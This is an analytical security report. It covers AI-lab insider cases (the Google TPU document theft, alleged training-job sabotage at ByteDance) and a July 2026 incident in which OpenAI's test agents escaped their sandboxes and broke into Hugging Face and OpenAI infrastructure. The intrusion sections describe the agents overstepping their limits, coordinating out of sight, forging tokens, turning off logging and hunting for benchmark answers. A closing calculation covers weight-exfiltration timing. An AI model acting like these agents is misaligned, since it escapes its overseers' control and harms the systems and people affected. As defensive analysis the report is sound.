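He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors wrote that this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

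Ding took documents, not model weights. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists their subjects: Google's own AI chips (called TPUs), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A reader would learn a lot from them about building a training cluster.

The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files. The government's final count was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors asked the jury to treat 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

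Google first confronted Ding in December 2023, after it detected a new upload to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. Later that month, he downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer.

On 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese startup. It locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and found the earlier uploads, 587 days after the first one.

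A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge left the theft convictions in place but overturned all the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

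On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also fined him $2,500, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000, according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

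### Which controls might have stopped Ding

Ding didn't need a shell on a training node, so requiring a certificate or broker for those nodes would not have affected him. But a company can also apply narrow roles, time limits and approvals to access to documents.

Narrower access would probably have reduced the loss. The indictment says that Google limited the documents to employees whose duties related to them, but Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury rejected the claim that the documents were not trade secrets, but the law requires only reasonable protection, which is much less strict than limiting each document to the people who need it. Ding worked on software for GPUs, and much of what he took concerned TPUs. If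 his role had given him access only to GPU systems, he might not have been able to open the TPU designs, though he could still have taken the GPU documents.

An expiry date on Ding's access would have made little difference, because he stayed in the same job and could have truthfully justified each renewal. An approver would have had no obvious reason to refuse an engineer who wanted to read about the system he worked on. If Google had required approval for every document, Ding would have needed about five approvals per working day. An attentive colleague might have noticed that pattern, but Google would have had to impose the same burden on every engineer.

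Google's systems already logged file transfers and looked for suspicious logins, such as an employee connecting from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Ding asked a former intern to swipe his badge at the office while he was in China. An earlier search of the upload logs would have exposed him, but he uploaded only about 40 pages a day on average, which an automatic alarm could easily miss.

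The limits on outgoing traffic at OpenAI and Anthropic might not have stopped Ding either. The fourteen thousand pages he took contain far less data than a large model, and he sent them to Google's own cloud service, which a list of approved destinations might well include. To block that route, a company has to distinguish its own accounts on a service from employees' personal ones.

### What happened at ByteDance

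ByteDance, Tian and Tian's former colleagues each give a different account. ByteDance gave its own in an internal notice in November 2024, which 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) summarizes. Tian gave his in a podcast in October 2026, which 杨 quotes in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (2026). The former colleagues then published a long report, and 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) gives its main claims.

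| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs | Stopped or froze another intern's program about five times | Altered files that several projects used, and made the damage look like random faults |

ByteDance said Tian was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. Tian said the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' jobs and that the team's leader had done nothing about it.

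The colleagues' version is the most serious. They say the trouble began with a small image-generation project that used a language model from the group's shared folder. Training kept failing until the project's lead researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the model, and a later check found that someone had altered the shared one. A larger video project then had sudden jumps in its error measure and unexplained crashes. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle searched for the cause until 30 July. The report alleges that Tian's scripts used administrator rights to replace files in PyTorch, a standard software library for training, and then restored the files' original timestamps.

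These are one side's claims. The authors signed the report with their real names, and 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) confirmed from public profiles that three of them had the expected backgrounds, including two who were lead authors on the video project. That is good evidence that the report is genuine, but it doesn't establish who altered the files. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) noted in mid-October that Tian had not yet replied to the technical allegations.

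In October 2024, social media posts described by Fortune (2024) alleged up to $10 million in damage, and others claimed that the attack affected more than 8,000 GPUs. ByteDance called these figures greatly exaggerated and said that the interference affected a research project in its commercial technology team, but no official projects or other business. A company has reason to play down such damage in public, but not when it sues for compensation. ByteDance asked the court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, about a ninth of the rumored loss, plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode (2024).

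A Beijing court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages. Bloomberg saw the judgment, and 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report. ByteDance appealed, and as of mid-October 2026 the higher court had not ruled.

### Which controls might have protected the training jobs

A narrower role would have helped in every version of the story. By his own account, Tian could stop another person's program, which an ordinary Linux user can't normally do. He also said the other intern had administrator rights, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026). The team may therefore have given interns such rights quite freely. If the colleagues are right, Tian could also change a model and a software library that other people's jobs depended on. A company can make such shared files read-only for everyone except a maintainer, and run each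 person's jobs under a separate account.

Expiring access would have achieved much less. An intern who uses the cluster every day will have a valid grant most of the time. A shared file altered during one grant would also keep spoiling other people's jobs after the grant ended.

Requiring interns to get approval for administrator rights might have helped, because an intern's request for root on a shared server is unusual enough to invite a question. But "I need to install a newer library" would have been a believable answer, and the approver would not have seen what Tian did next. Under Google's method, where a colleague approves individual commands, the colleague would at least have seen a direct attempt to overwrite part of PyTorch.

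If the colleagues' dates are right, engineers on three sites spent months looking for a fault. A log of commands and file changes, kept on another machine, could have shown them within hours who had replaced the file. Restoring the file's timestamp hides the change from someone who looks at the file, but it doesn't alter a log stored elsewhere. Comparing the shared files' checksums with those of the published versions would also have revealed the alteration, though not who made it, and this check doesn't depend on access controls.

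After ByteDance identified him, Tian said, he quickly lost access to all its systems, even the office chat program.

### Why colleagues rarely refuse

An approver who suspects a colleague will nearly always be wrong. Suppose a company's engineers make 10,000 access requests a year, one of which is malicious, and its fairly careful approvers challenge half of all malicious requests and 2% of honest ones. They will challenge about 200 honest requests a year and catch one malicious request every two years on average. To an approver, questioning people seems to produce only delay and irritation.

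Approvers also feel more immediate pressure to accept requests than to refuse them. Refusing an honest request may leave a training run idle, and the requester will complain the same day, while the harm from accepting a malicious one may appear months later and never be connected to the approval. The approver will also usually need a favor from the requester soon. The former intern who swiped Ding's badge may have thought of it as a small favor.

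Few published studies measure how well people judge colleagues' access requests. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of prompts, and it suggests that people become less careful when prompts are repeated.

According to Uber's account of its September 2022 breach, an intruder who had a contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. Microsoft, which sells login software, reported that month that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If this vendor figure is roughly right, an intruder with the passwords of 300 employees could expect about three of them to approve the first request.

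*Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, uses a much larger dataset. Chrome and Firefox collected it from their users, and it covers more than 25 million security warnings. When the browser could not verify a website's identity, users ignored 70% of the warnings in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox. Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning, so fatigue may explain part of the difference. Users ignored far fewer warnings about malware and phishing, roughly a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox.

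Doctors face a similar stream of prompts from medical software. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary-care clinicians and found that they became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. The study was observational, so complicated patients may account for some of the effect.

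None of these people were judging a colleague. An approver may know what the requester is working on and can call to ask, which makes the task easier. But a malicious access request looks like all the others, while a browser warning states that something may be wrong. The studies support keeping the number of requests low, as Google does by sending most work through safe proxies, but they don't show what share of malicious requests a company's approvers would catch.

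A company could measure this itself by having its security team occasionally submit false requests from real employees' accounts, with those employees' consent, and count how many the approvers refuse. Some of the requests should give a poor reason, such as a ticket about a different cluster, and others a convincing one. If approvers refuse only the requests with poor reasons, they are reading the requests, but reading is not enough to catch a false request with a convincing reason.

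### Deterrence and the value of a record

Supporters of approval systems can reasonably reply that someone who has to write down a reason and involve a named colleague may decide not to attempt misuse. If they do attempt it, investigators can start from the written reason and the colleague. An approval system could therefore be worth having even if the approvers never refused a request.

The argument about investigations is well supported. Once Google had a reason to examine Ding, it found almost a year of concealed uploads in its stored logs. But a company can keep such logs without requiring anyone to approve access.

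A written reason adds evidence of what the person claimed to be doing at the time, which is useful because intent is often the hardest thing to prove. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), the judge found overwhelming evidence that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his startup, but not enough evidence that he had meant to benefit the Chinese government. If Ding had needed to explain each batch of documents, a false explanation would have been further evidence of deception, though it probably would not have been enough to sustain the espionage counts.

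Records of access grants might have settled part of the dispute at ByteDance over how long the interference lasted. A list of when Tian had administrator rights, on which machines and for what stated purpose would have made either his account or his former colleagues' much harder to believe. It would not have covered changes he could make with his ordinary permissions, because he would not have had to request access for those.

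Deterrence is harder to assess. Ding worked at a company that told its staff to protect its secrets and logged their file transfers, but he went ahead using a method that was harder to detect. Two cases can't show that deterrence fails, though, because nobody can count the employees who considered something similar and decided against it.

The penalties may not deter others much. Ding received less than a year in prison. Tian has to pay about $70,000 before the lost wages, and his new company has raised nearly $30 million from investors. He said on the podcast that the attention had been good for the business. For someone considering stealing model weights, the chance of being caught quickly probably matters more than the sentence, because quick discovery might also prevent them from using the weights.

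Deterrence also works only on people who expect to be identified. An intruder who controls an engineer's laptop sends requests in the engineer's name, so the engineer will be the first suspect. The record is still useful, because investigators can ask the engineer which requests were genuine.

Naming the approver also puts some pressure on that person. Approvers who expect questions from a security team have a reason to read a request before accepting it. But if the company punishes every honest mistake, approvers may keep quiet when they later realize they should have refused.

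## The July 2026 intrusions at Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They got in by exploiting software flaws, then moved around mainly with valid credentials. Both companies published detailed timelines, which show unusually clearly how soon the agents used each credential they stole.

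OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately in sandboxes without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they instead used an unapproved message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days. They were looking for answers to the test, which included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

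Most of the credentials were machine credentials, which programs use to identify themselves to other programs. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials. OpenAI's technical report lists no engineer's server login among the stolen credentials, so stricter rules for those logins would have changed little. But training nodes hold machine credentials too, and an engineer who has root on a node for one approved hour can usually copy them.

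### From one worker to several clusters

At 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face worker, a program that processes users' datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one worker to administrative access across several of Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters in less than 13 hours.

The table combines times from OpenAI's report with times from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as reported in Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). All times are in UTC, and the date is 11 July unless the table gives another.

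| Credential | When the agents took it | First known use | What it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary cloud credentials | Not stated | 17:33 | Lists of networks, clusters and software stores |
| Database password | Not stated | 19:59 | One internal database |
| Private key for code repositories | 19:32 | 12 July, 22:59 | Private source code |
| Key for joining the company's private network | 20:18 (OpenAI) or 20:23 (Hugging Face) | 21:23 | Network access for 181 machines |
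| Secret of the Kubernetes access tool | 22:43 (Hugging Face) or shortly before midnight (OpenAI) | At once, or around midnight | The two companies disagree |
| Signing key for storage tokens | Not stated | 12 July, 09:50 | Private files |

According to Hugging Face's timeline, the agents reached the access tool 6 hours and 36 minutes after their first command. A 12-hour certificate like Isambard-AI's, issued at the time of that first command, would still have been valid for more than five hours after they reached the tool.

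noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 recorded actions for 11 July, or one every 11 seconds on average. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the whole campaign failed, according to Fortune (2026). Failure cost the agents little, because they could try something else within seconds. Hugging Face concluded, in a passage that Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes, that such agents make ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders.

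The agents were also fairly careful. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agents sent every destructive request to the cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the action. An intruder can use this mode to learn what a stolen credential permits without breaking anything, so staff can't rely on a sudden failure to alert them.

Hugging Face cut off the agents on Monday 13 July. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they had been inside the company's systems for about two and a half days.

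### The store of 136 keys

At 20:23 on 11 July, an agent read one stored object containing 136 production keys. Tailscale (2026), the company whose private network Hugging Face used, describes such stores of long-lived keys as standard practice. Programs run at all hours with nobody present to log in for them, so engineers give them keys that keep working.

Replacing the credentials in the store took far more work than reading them, which took one action. The same is true of old SSH keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution.

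Even if the keys had lasted only an hour, an agent that read this store would have obtained 136 working keys, because the store has to hold current keys for the programs that use them. But the agent would have had to keep its access and return for new keys, and once the company shut it out, its copies would have expired on their own.

An intruder may need very little time to use a stolen password. An agent used the database password six minutes after gaining root on a node. The password had no expiry date and was stored in a worker's settings, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*. Delinea sells credential management software, so it has a reason to emphasize the missing expiry date, but a password that changed every hour would probably have worked just as well for those six minutes. Hugging Face found no changes to the database and no sign of bulk copying.

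Expiry might have done more to protect the code repositories. The agents found the private key at 19:32 on 11 July and, as far as OpenAI's timeline shows, first used it more than 27 hours later. A key valid for 12 hours would have expired by then. But the agents still controlled some of the workers and might have found the replacement key.

A second control, network-level protection of Hugging Face's repositories, may explain the delay. The agents got past it by joining the company's private network. Less than two hours after one of their machines joined on 12 July, they were downloading source code, and they eventually took four private repositories. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* adds that they obtained a token that could change code as well as read it. An agent used such access to edit a private repository and propose the change, but the change never reached production.

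The clearest case for expiry comes from credentials that people had leaked before the agents arrived. On 10 July, an agent found working tokens for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The evening before, agents had found a login for another company's storage service in a public archive of pasted text and used it 45 minutes later. No program was refreshing the leaked copies, so if the tokens had expired after a day, most would probably have been useless by the time an agent found them, although OpenAI doesn't say how long they had been public.

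### One network key, 181 machines

One of the 136 keys was for adding machines to Hugging Face's private network. Hugging Face had created it for continuous integration, the automatic testing of new code. The key was reusable, and each machine that joined with it received the same network access as a test machine.

The agents copied the key to sandboxes outside Hugging Face and enrolled 181 machines during the campaign. Each machine had a random name and a new address, according to Intelliway, so blocking them one by one would have achieved little.

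The two companies' timelines don't match exactly. Hugging Face reports that the agents enrolled a compromised node at 21:23 on 11 July and began enrolling outside sandboxes at 01:03 the next morning. OpenAI reports that an outside sandbox joined at 22:59 on 12 July, almost 22 hours later. The companies may be describing different machines, since there were many.

If the key had expired an hour after the theft, every enrollment the agents attempted from 01:03 onward would have failed. But each enrolled machine gets its own key, so a machine that had joined within that hour could normally have stayed. A single-use key would have admitted at most one machine, even if it had been valid for a year, and none if a real test machine had already used it.

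### Two accounts of the access tool's secret

Hugging Face used a tool to manage access to its Kubernetes clusters. From OpenAI's description, it appears to be an access broker or something close to one, with a small program called a connector that holds a secret. An agent used a token taken from a worker to read that secret.

The companies differ on how much access the secret gave. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face wrote that the agent had full administrative rights on two clusters within one second. Several clusters shared the secret, and Kubernetes treated anyone who held it as a member of system:masters, a built-in group whose members can do anything on a cluster.

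According to OpenAI, the agent used the secret to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and then got "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster. That wording is puzzling, because a Kubernetes administrator can normally change things as well as read them.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI described what the agent did, while Hugging Face described what the secret allowed. OpenAI could reconstruct the agent's commands and the answers it received. Hugging Face could also look up the permissions on its own clusters, so it was better placed to know the full risk. OpenAI also reports that early on 12 July, agents started programs in two connected clusters, one of them with access to the host machine's files. Starting a program requires more than read-only access, but OpenAI doesn't say that the agents used the access tool's secret to do it.

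An operator should plan for Hugging Face's version in any case, because the next intruder may use everything the secret allows. The one-second figure is due more to the shared secret than to the agent's speed, because the agent didn't have to steal anything else to enter the second cluster. Separate secrets would have forced it to find another, but no practical expiry time would have run out in one second.

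### Temporary credentials and the requests that Kubernetes refused

Some of the credentials the agents stole were short-lived. They took from Hugging Face's workers both the temporary credentials that a cloud provider usually gives a server and the service tokens that identify programs running on Kubernetes to the cluster.

One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, used a node's temporary credentials to try to explore a cluster. It could read the details of that node and of its own worker, but Kubernetes denied its requests for a wider list of what was running and for the secrets stored on the cluster.

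Another agent had a worker's service token with permission to read the access tool's secret, which led to administrative access. The other agent's credential led to almost no further access. OpenAI doesn't give the lifetime of either credential, but both worked when the agents tried them, so the different results came from their permissions.

The agents could also obtain more tokens, so expiry times alone would not keep them out. OpenAI reports that one agent used Kubernetes' ordinary function for issuing service tokens on its way to becoming root on a node.

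Restricting where a credential works would have helped in one instance. At 17:33 on 11 July, the agents used temporary cloud credentials from addresses outside Hugging Face. If the cloud provider had accepted those credentials only from the company's own network, these requests would have failed. The source-address option in an SSH certificate applies the same kind of restriction, which is easier to use for a server than for a researcher who travels. The agents could still have sent the requests through the worker, but Hugging Face would have had a better chance of seeing them there.

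### New administrator tokens at OpenAI

The intrusion at OpenAI centered on Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Artifactory accepts signed tokens, so anyone with the signing key can create a token that names them as an administrator, much as anyone with a certificate authority's key can forge certificates.

The agents first became administrators on 26 June, without that key. At 20:15, they exploited a flaw in the part of the server that renews tokens and obtained an administrator's token. Thirteen minutes later, they used it to create an administrator account, and nine minutes after that they created a second one. These accounts didn't depend on the token, so its lifetime hardly mattered by then. OpenAI found one of the accounts on 5 July, took the server offline and rebuilt it.

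On 13 July, agents exploited another flaw and stole the signing key itself. They used it to forge an administrator's token, which the rebuilt server accepted. Half an hour later, they were using such a token to list the server's users and permissions.

Six days later, agents running a different OpenAI model found the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens. The earlier agents had left all of it in a part of the server that anyone could read without logging in. The later agents made a new administrator's token, and the server accepted it.

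An expiry date would not have stopped the agents, because the forger of a token chooses its expiry date, as with forged certificates. Even if the server had rejected every token older than an hour, the agents could have made a new one each hour. Deleting the account or program that an earlier agent had left would not have worked either. OpenAI notes that the agents could make new credentials whenever they wanted, so they didn't need to keep anything running on the server. To shut them out, staff had to replace the signing key or stop using the server.

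The same thing happened on a smaller scale at Hugging Face, where agents forged a token from stolen signing material and used it to download a 731-megabyte private file.

### Five and a half hours from alert to response

OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when it detected unusual requests involving Artifactory's permissions. At 14:43, the agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service where OpenAI stored them. The secrets included master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the monitoring software's own sensors. At 15:59, an agent had root access on one of the cluster's nodes. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

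Keeping secrets in a dedicated service, though good practice, did not help much here because the agents used stolen credentials to retrieve them. Few approval systems would slow this down, because companies set up such services to let programs fetch secrets without human approval.

OpenAI now allows 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm after a serious alert. Counted from 12:03, that limit would have stopped the agents more than two hours before they read the secrets. But OpenAI might not have classed the first alert as serious. Its responders had linked earlier suspicious activity to the same test on 27 June and advised that the test didn't need to stop.

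In the first hours of 20 July, responders did the following:

- They stopped six programs that the agents had started on Kubernetes.
- They disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used as message boards.
- They deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

They also reinstalled the nodes they knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from the sandbox environment so that a forged token would be useless there.

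OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files and warned the company the same day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. Until the warning, the two companies had been investigating the same intruders without knowing it.

OpenAI doesn't report that the agents copied any model weights. It locked down the weights of the research model and related models, and reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything running them. Six days later it found another checkpoint from the same family in use. Finding every running copy took more than a week, even though OpenAI was searching urgently.

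### The changes that OpenAI announced

OpenAI's new measures mostly concern networks and monitoring. It now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes, which are virtual machines, and neither a program nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits. OpenAI is also adding decoys, sensors that look for programs gaining extra privileges, and a way to stop every test of a given type at once. It also uses its own models to attack its research environment and look for gaps.

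OpenAI says it now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the estimate is optimistic because OpenAI tuned the monitor after studying this incident.

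OpenAI also promised tighter control over access to model weights but gave no details. The technical report lists least privilege among the essentials of security, but its list of changes includes no maximum lifetime for machine credentials and no new limit on how many systems one credential can open. OpenAI may have such rules without having published them. It would be useful to know whether it does, because the agents got so far by finding credentials and using the access those credentials gave.

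### What hardening might have changed, according to Tailscale

Tailscale says that the agents found no flaw in its product, but that the company should have made safer settings easier to choose. Tailscale has a commercial interest in the subject, because Hugging Face is a customer and it sells several of the remedies it recommends. Its account is still informative, partly because the company criticizes its own defaults.

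Its main recommendation is to replace the reusable key with workload identity. A test machine gets a short-lived signed statement of its identity from its cloud provider, and the private network admits the machine on that basis. The store then holds no permanent key to steal. The outside sandboxes and the compromised workers would have failed this check if Hugging Face had configured it to accept only test machines. An intruder who controlled a real test machine could still have joined the network.

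Tailscale also recommends a proxy that holds the keys and adds them to each program's requests, so that the program never sees them. A company Tailscale bought a few months earlier makes such a proxy. Tailscale writes that this product, fully deployed, would have prevented the agents from reading the 136 keys and would have logged every attempt to use one. The first claim is reasonable if every program can work through the proxy. But an agent that controlled a worker could still have sent requests through the proxy as that worker, and the security of all the keys would depend on the proxy.

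A third option, which Tailscale calls Tailnet Lock, requires a trusted machine to approve each new machine. With some programming, the trusted machine could check that every test machine comes from a known range of addresses. This form of second approval would suit this case well, because 181 requests from unfamiliar addresses are much easier to recognize as false than an engineer's request to fix a stalled training run.

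The agents turned off logging on the machines they enrolled. If a customer has enabled network logs, though, the machine at the other end of each connection still records it, and a mismatch between the two machines' logs can raise an alarm. Tailscale admits that this takes careful setup, and that tying a machine's key to a chip so that nobody can copy it is off by default on Linux and Windows because it caused problems on some hardware. That protection would not have helped here, because the agents enrolled new machines instead of copying the keys of existing ones.

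The agents already had root on a node when they first accessed the private network. Better enrollment would probably have kept out the 181 machines and might have protected the source code, but it would not have protected the access tool's secret, which the agents read on the cluster itself.

### How long a credential lasts and how much it opens

Four credentials from the two intrusions show why lifetime alone is a poor measure of risk.

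| Credential | Lifetime | What it allowed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that OpenAI's Artifactory issued without a login | One year | No administrative actions | The agents' next attempts to become administrator failed |
| A Hugging Face node's temporary credentials | Not stated | Reading about that node and its worker | Kubernetes refused wider requests |
| The access tool's secret | Not stated | Everything on several clusters, by Hugging Face's account | Administrative rights on two clusters within a second |
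| A forged Artifactory administrator token | Whatever the agents chose | Everything on that server | Agents regained control after six days |

The year-long tokens did the least obvious damage. Narrow permissions stopped the agents only until they found a new flaw, which they used to steal the signing key four days later. Removing a credential's access to other clusters is usually a better first step than shortening its life from a day to an hour, because an hour is still long enough for agents that use a password within six minutes.

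Short-lived credentials are still useful against leaked and forgotten copies. The SANS Internet Storm Center recommends them along with least privilege and monitoring for machine identities that behave strangely.

Operators of training clusters can check their own exposure by logging in to one training node as root, listing every credential they can read there, and trying each one from another machine. The credential that the training program uses to save checkpoints, for example, should open only that run's checkpoints and should fail outside the cluster. The node should hold no signing keys. If the list includes a permanent key to the storage system, an engineer with an approved one-hour grant can copy it and keep access for years.

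## How much a shorter window is worth: a worked calculation

An AI company that replaces permanent accounts with four-hour grants can cut the hours of open access to its training nodes more than a hundredfold, but the risk from some attackers falls much less. This section roughly estimates the difference for a hypothetical company whose engineers sometimes need root on those nodes. Every value in the table is an assumption.

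| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Engineers who may get root on the training nodes | 200 |
| Grants per week, for all engineers together | 60 |
| Length of a grant | 4 hours |
| What the intruder controls | One engineer's laptop |
| Size of the model weights | 1 terabyte |
| Outgoing connection | 10 gigabits per second, or 100 megabits per second with a cap |
| Approvers per request | 2 |
| Chance that one approver catches a bad request | 60% |

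### Account-hours

An account-hour is one hour during which one account can open a root shell. If all 200 engineers have standing access, the company has 200 × 168 = 33,600 account-hours of exposure a week. If it instead issues 60 four-hour grants a week, it has 60 × 4 = 240, or 1/140 as many.

The closest published estimate comes from Temporal, a software company with more than 150 AWS accounts. *Rolling out access hours at Temporal* (Sherman, 2023) assumes that half the engineers need half the accounts for half of each day, which leaves ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, of the original access hours. If those engineers need only four hours a day instead of twelve, the share falls below 5%. Sherman guessed these needs rather than measuring them from Temporal's logs, and concedes that just-in-time access alone won't stop a persistent attacker.

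The 140-fold reduction applies to a thief who copies one engineer's credentials at a random moment and can't come back. The chance that the engineer has a grant at that moment is 240 ÷ 33,600, or 0.7%. If the engineer does have one, an average of two of its four hours remain.

The figure is misleading if an intruder can choose among engineers. On average, 1.4 grants are open at any moment (240 grant-hours per week ÷ 168 hours in a week). If the engineers make all their requests during a 40-hour working week, about six grants are open at any time during working hours, so someone at the company almost always has root on a training node during the day.

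### An intruder who waits

An intruder who controls an engineer's laptop can wait until the engineer gets a grant for ordinary work, and then use that grant. Sixty grants a week among 200 engineers is 0.3 per engineer per week, so the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3 weeks.

The chance of at least one grant within *t* weeks is 1 − e^(−0.3*t*), where e is about 2.718. A day-by-day calculation gives nearly the same answer. The engineer has about a 4.3% chance of getting a grant on any one day, so the chance of 14 days without one is 0.957¹⁴, or about 54%. That leaves a 46% chance of at least one grant in two weeks, compared with 45% from the formula, which uses ever shorter intervals instead of days. The formula assumes that grants come at random times and at a steady rate. Real grants are less regular, since a run that keeps failing may lead to several requests in one week.

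How long an intruder can wait depends on how soon someone notices. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the median dwell time, the time between a break-in and its detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days a year earlier. In the invented company, the intruder would have a 38% chance of a grant in 11 days and a 45% chance in 14. Mandiant (2026) links the increase to attackers who hide in devices at the edge of the network, where the usual monitoring tools don't run.

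The median for espionage was 122 days, which gives more than 99%. Mandiant found the same median for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. At this company, such a worker might not need to wait for anyone, because they could request grants as an employee.

Detection times vary widely around the median. If defenders had the same chance of finding the intruder every day, the chance of a grant before detection would be 46% with a 14-day median and 88% with a 122-day median. Mandiant's figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, and few of the victims' systems are likely to resemble an AI training cluster.

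Replacing standing access therefore reduces the laptop intruder's chance of getting root from nearly 100% to about 45%, a factor of about two rather than 140. A patient spy's chance hardly falls, but the defenders gain an average of three weeks to notice the intrusion.

Shortening the grants doesn't help here. If each grant lasted one hour instead of four, the account-hours would fall from 240 to 60, but the intruder's chance would still be 45%, because an hour is enough to use a grant and the number of grants wouldn't change.

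Engineers also differ widely from the average of 0.3 grants a week. Someone who looks after the main training run might get three. An intruder on that person's laptop would wait an average of 2.3 days for a grant and have a more than 99% chance of seeing one within two weeks. An intruder who controlled ten average laptops would have the same odds.

### Four hours and one terabyte

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the time a thief needs to copy the weights. The table also shows the times for a thief who first compresses the weights 16-fold, and for a much lower cap.

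| Outgoing rate | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 62.5 gigabytes (compressed) | Most that can leave in 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | 18 terabytes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 180 gigabytes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 1.8 gigabytes |

Without a bandwidth cap, the thief finishes copying the weights long before the grant ends. With a cap of 100 megabits per second, the thief can copy only 180 gigabytes in four hours, less than a fifth of the uncompressed weights. The time limit therefore protects the weights only when combined with a bandwidth limit, such as Anthropic's. The copying must also stop when the grant ends, because a script left running in the background would finish the next day.

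Even if the copying does stop, the intruder can continue with the next grant. Six grants would be enough to copy the whole terabyte, and an engineer who gets 0.3 grants a week will take 20 weeks on average to receive six.

A cap on the total data leaving a data center protects the weights independently of the access grant. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, a thief can't have stolen more than that, whatever the method of attack. But 10 gigabytes may be worth more than it seems.

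Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief can compress weights much further than a company that has to run the model efficiently, because the thief can repair the damage later with extra training. They compressed a small open model 16-fold with little loss of ability. They think larger models may be easier to compress, but their evidence is less direct because they did not test how well a large model worked after such compression and repair. If 16-fold compression worked on the invented company's model, the thief could copy it in 83 minutes at 100 megabits per second. For the four-hour limit to stop the thief from finishing the copy, the company would have to lower the cap below about 35 megabits per second.

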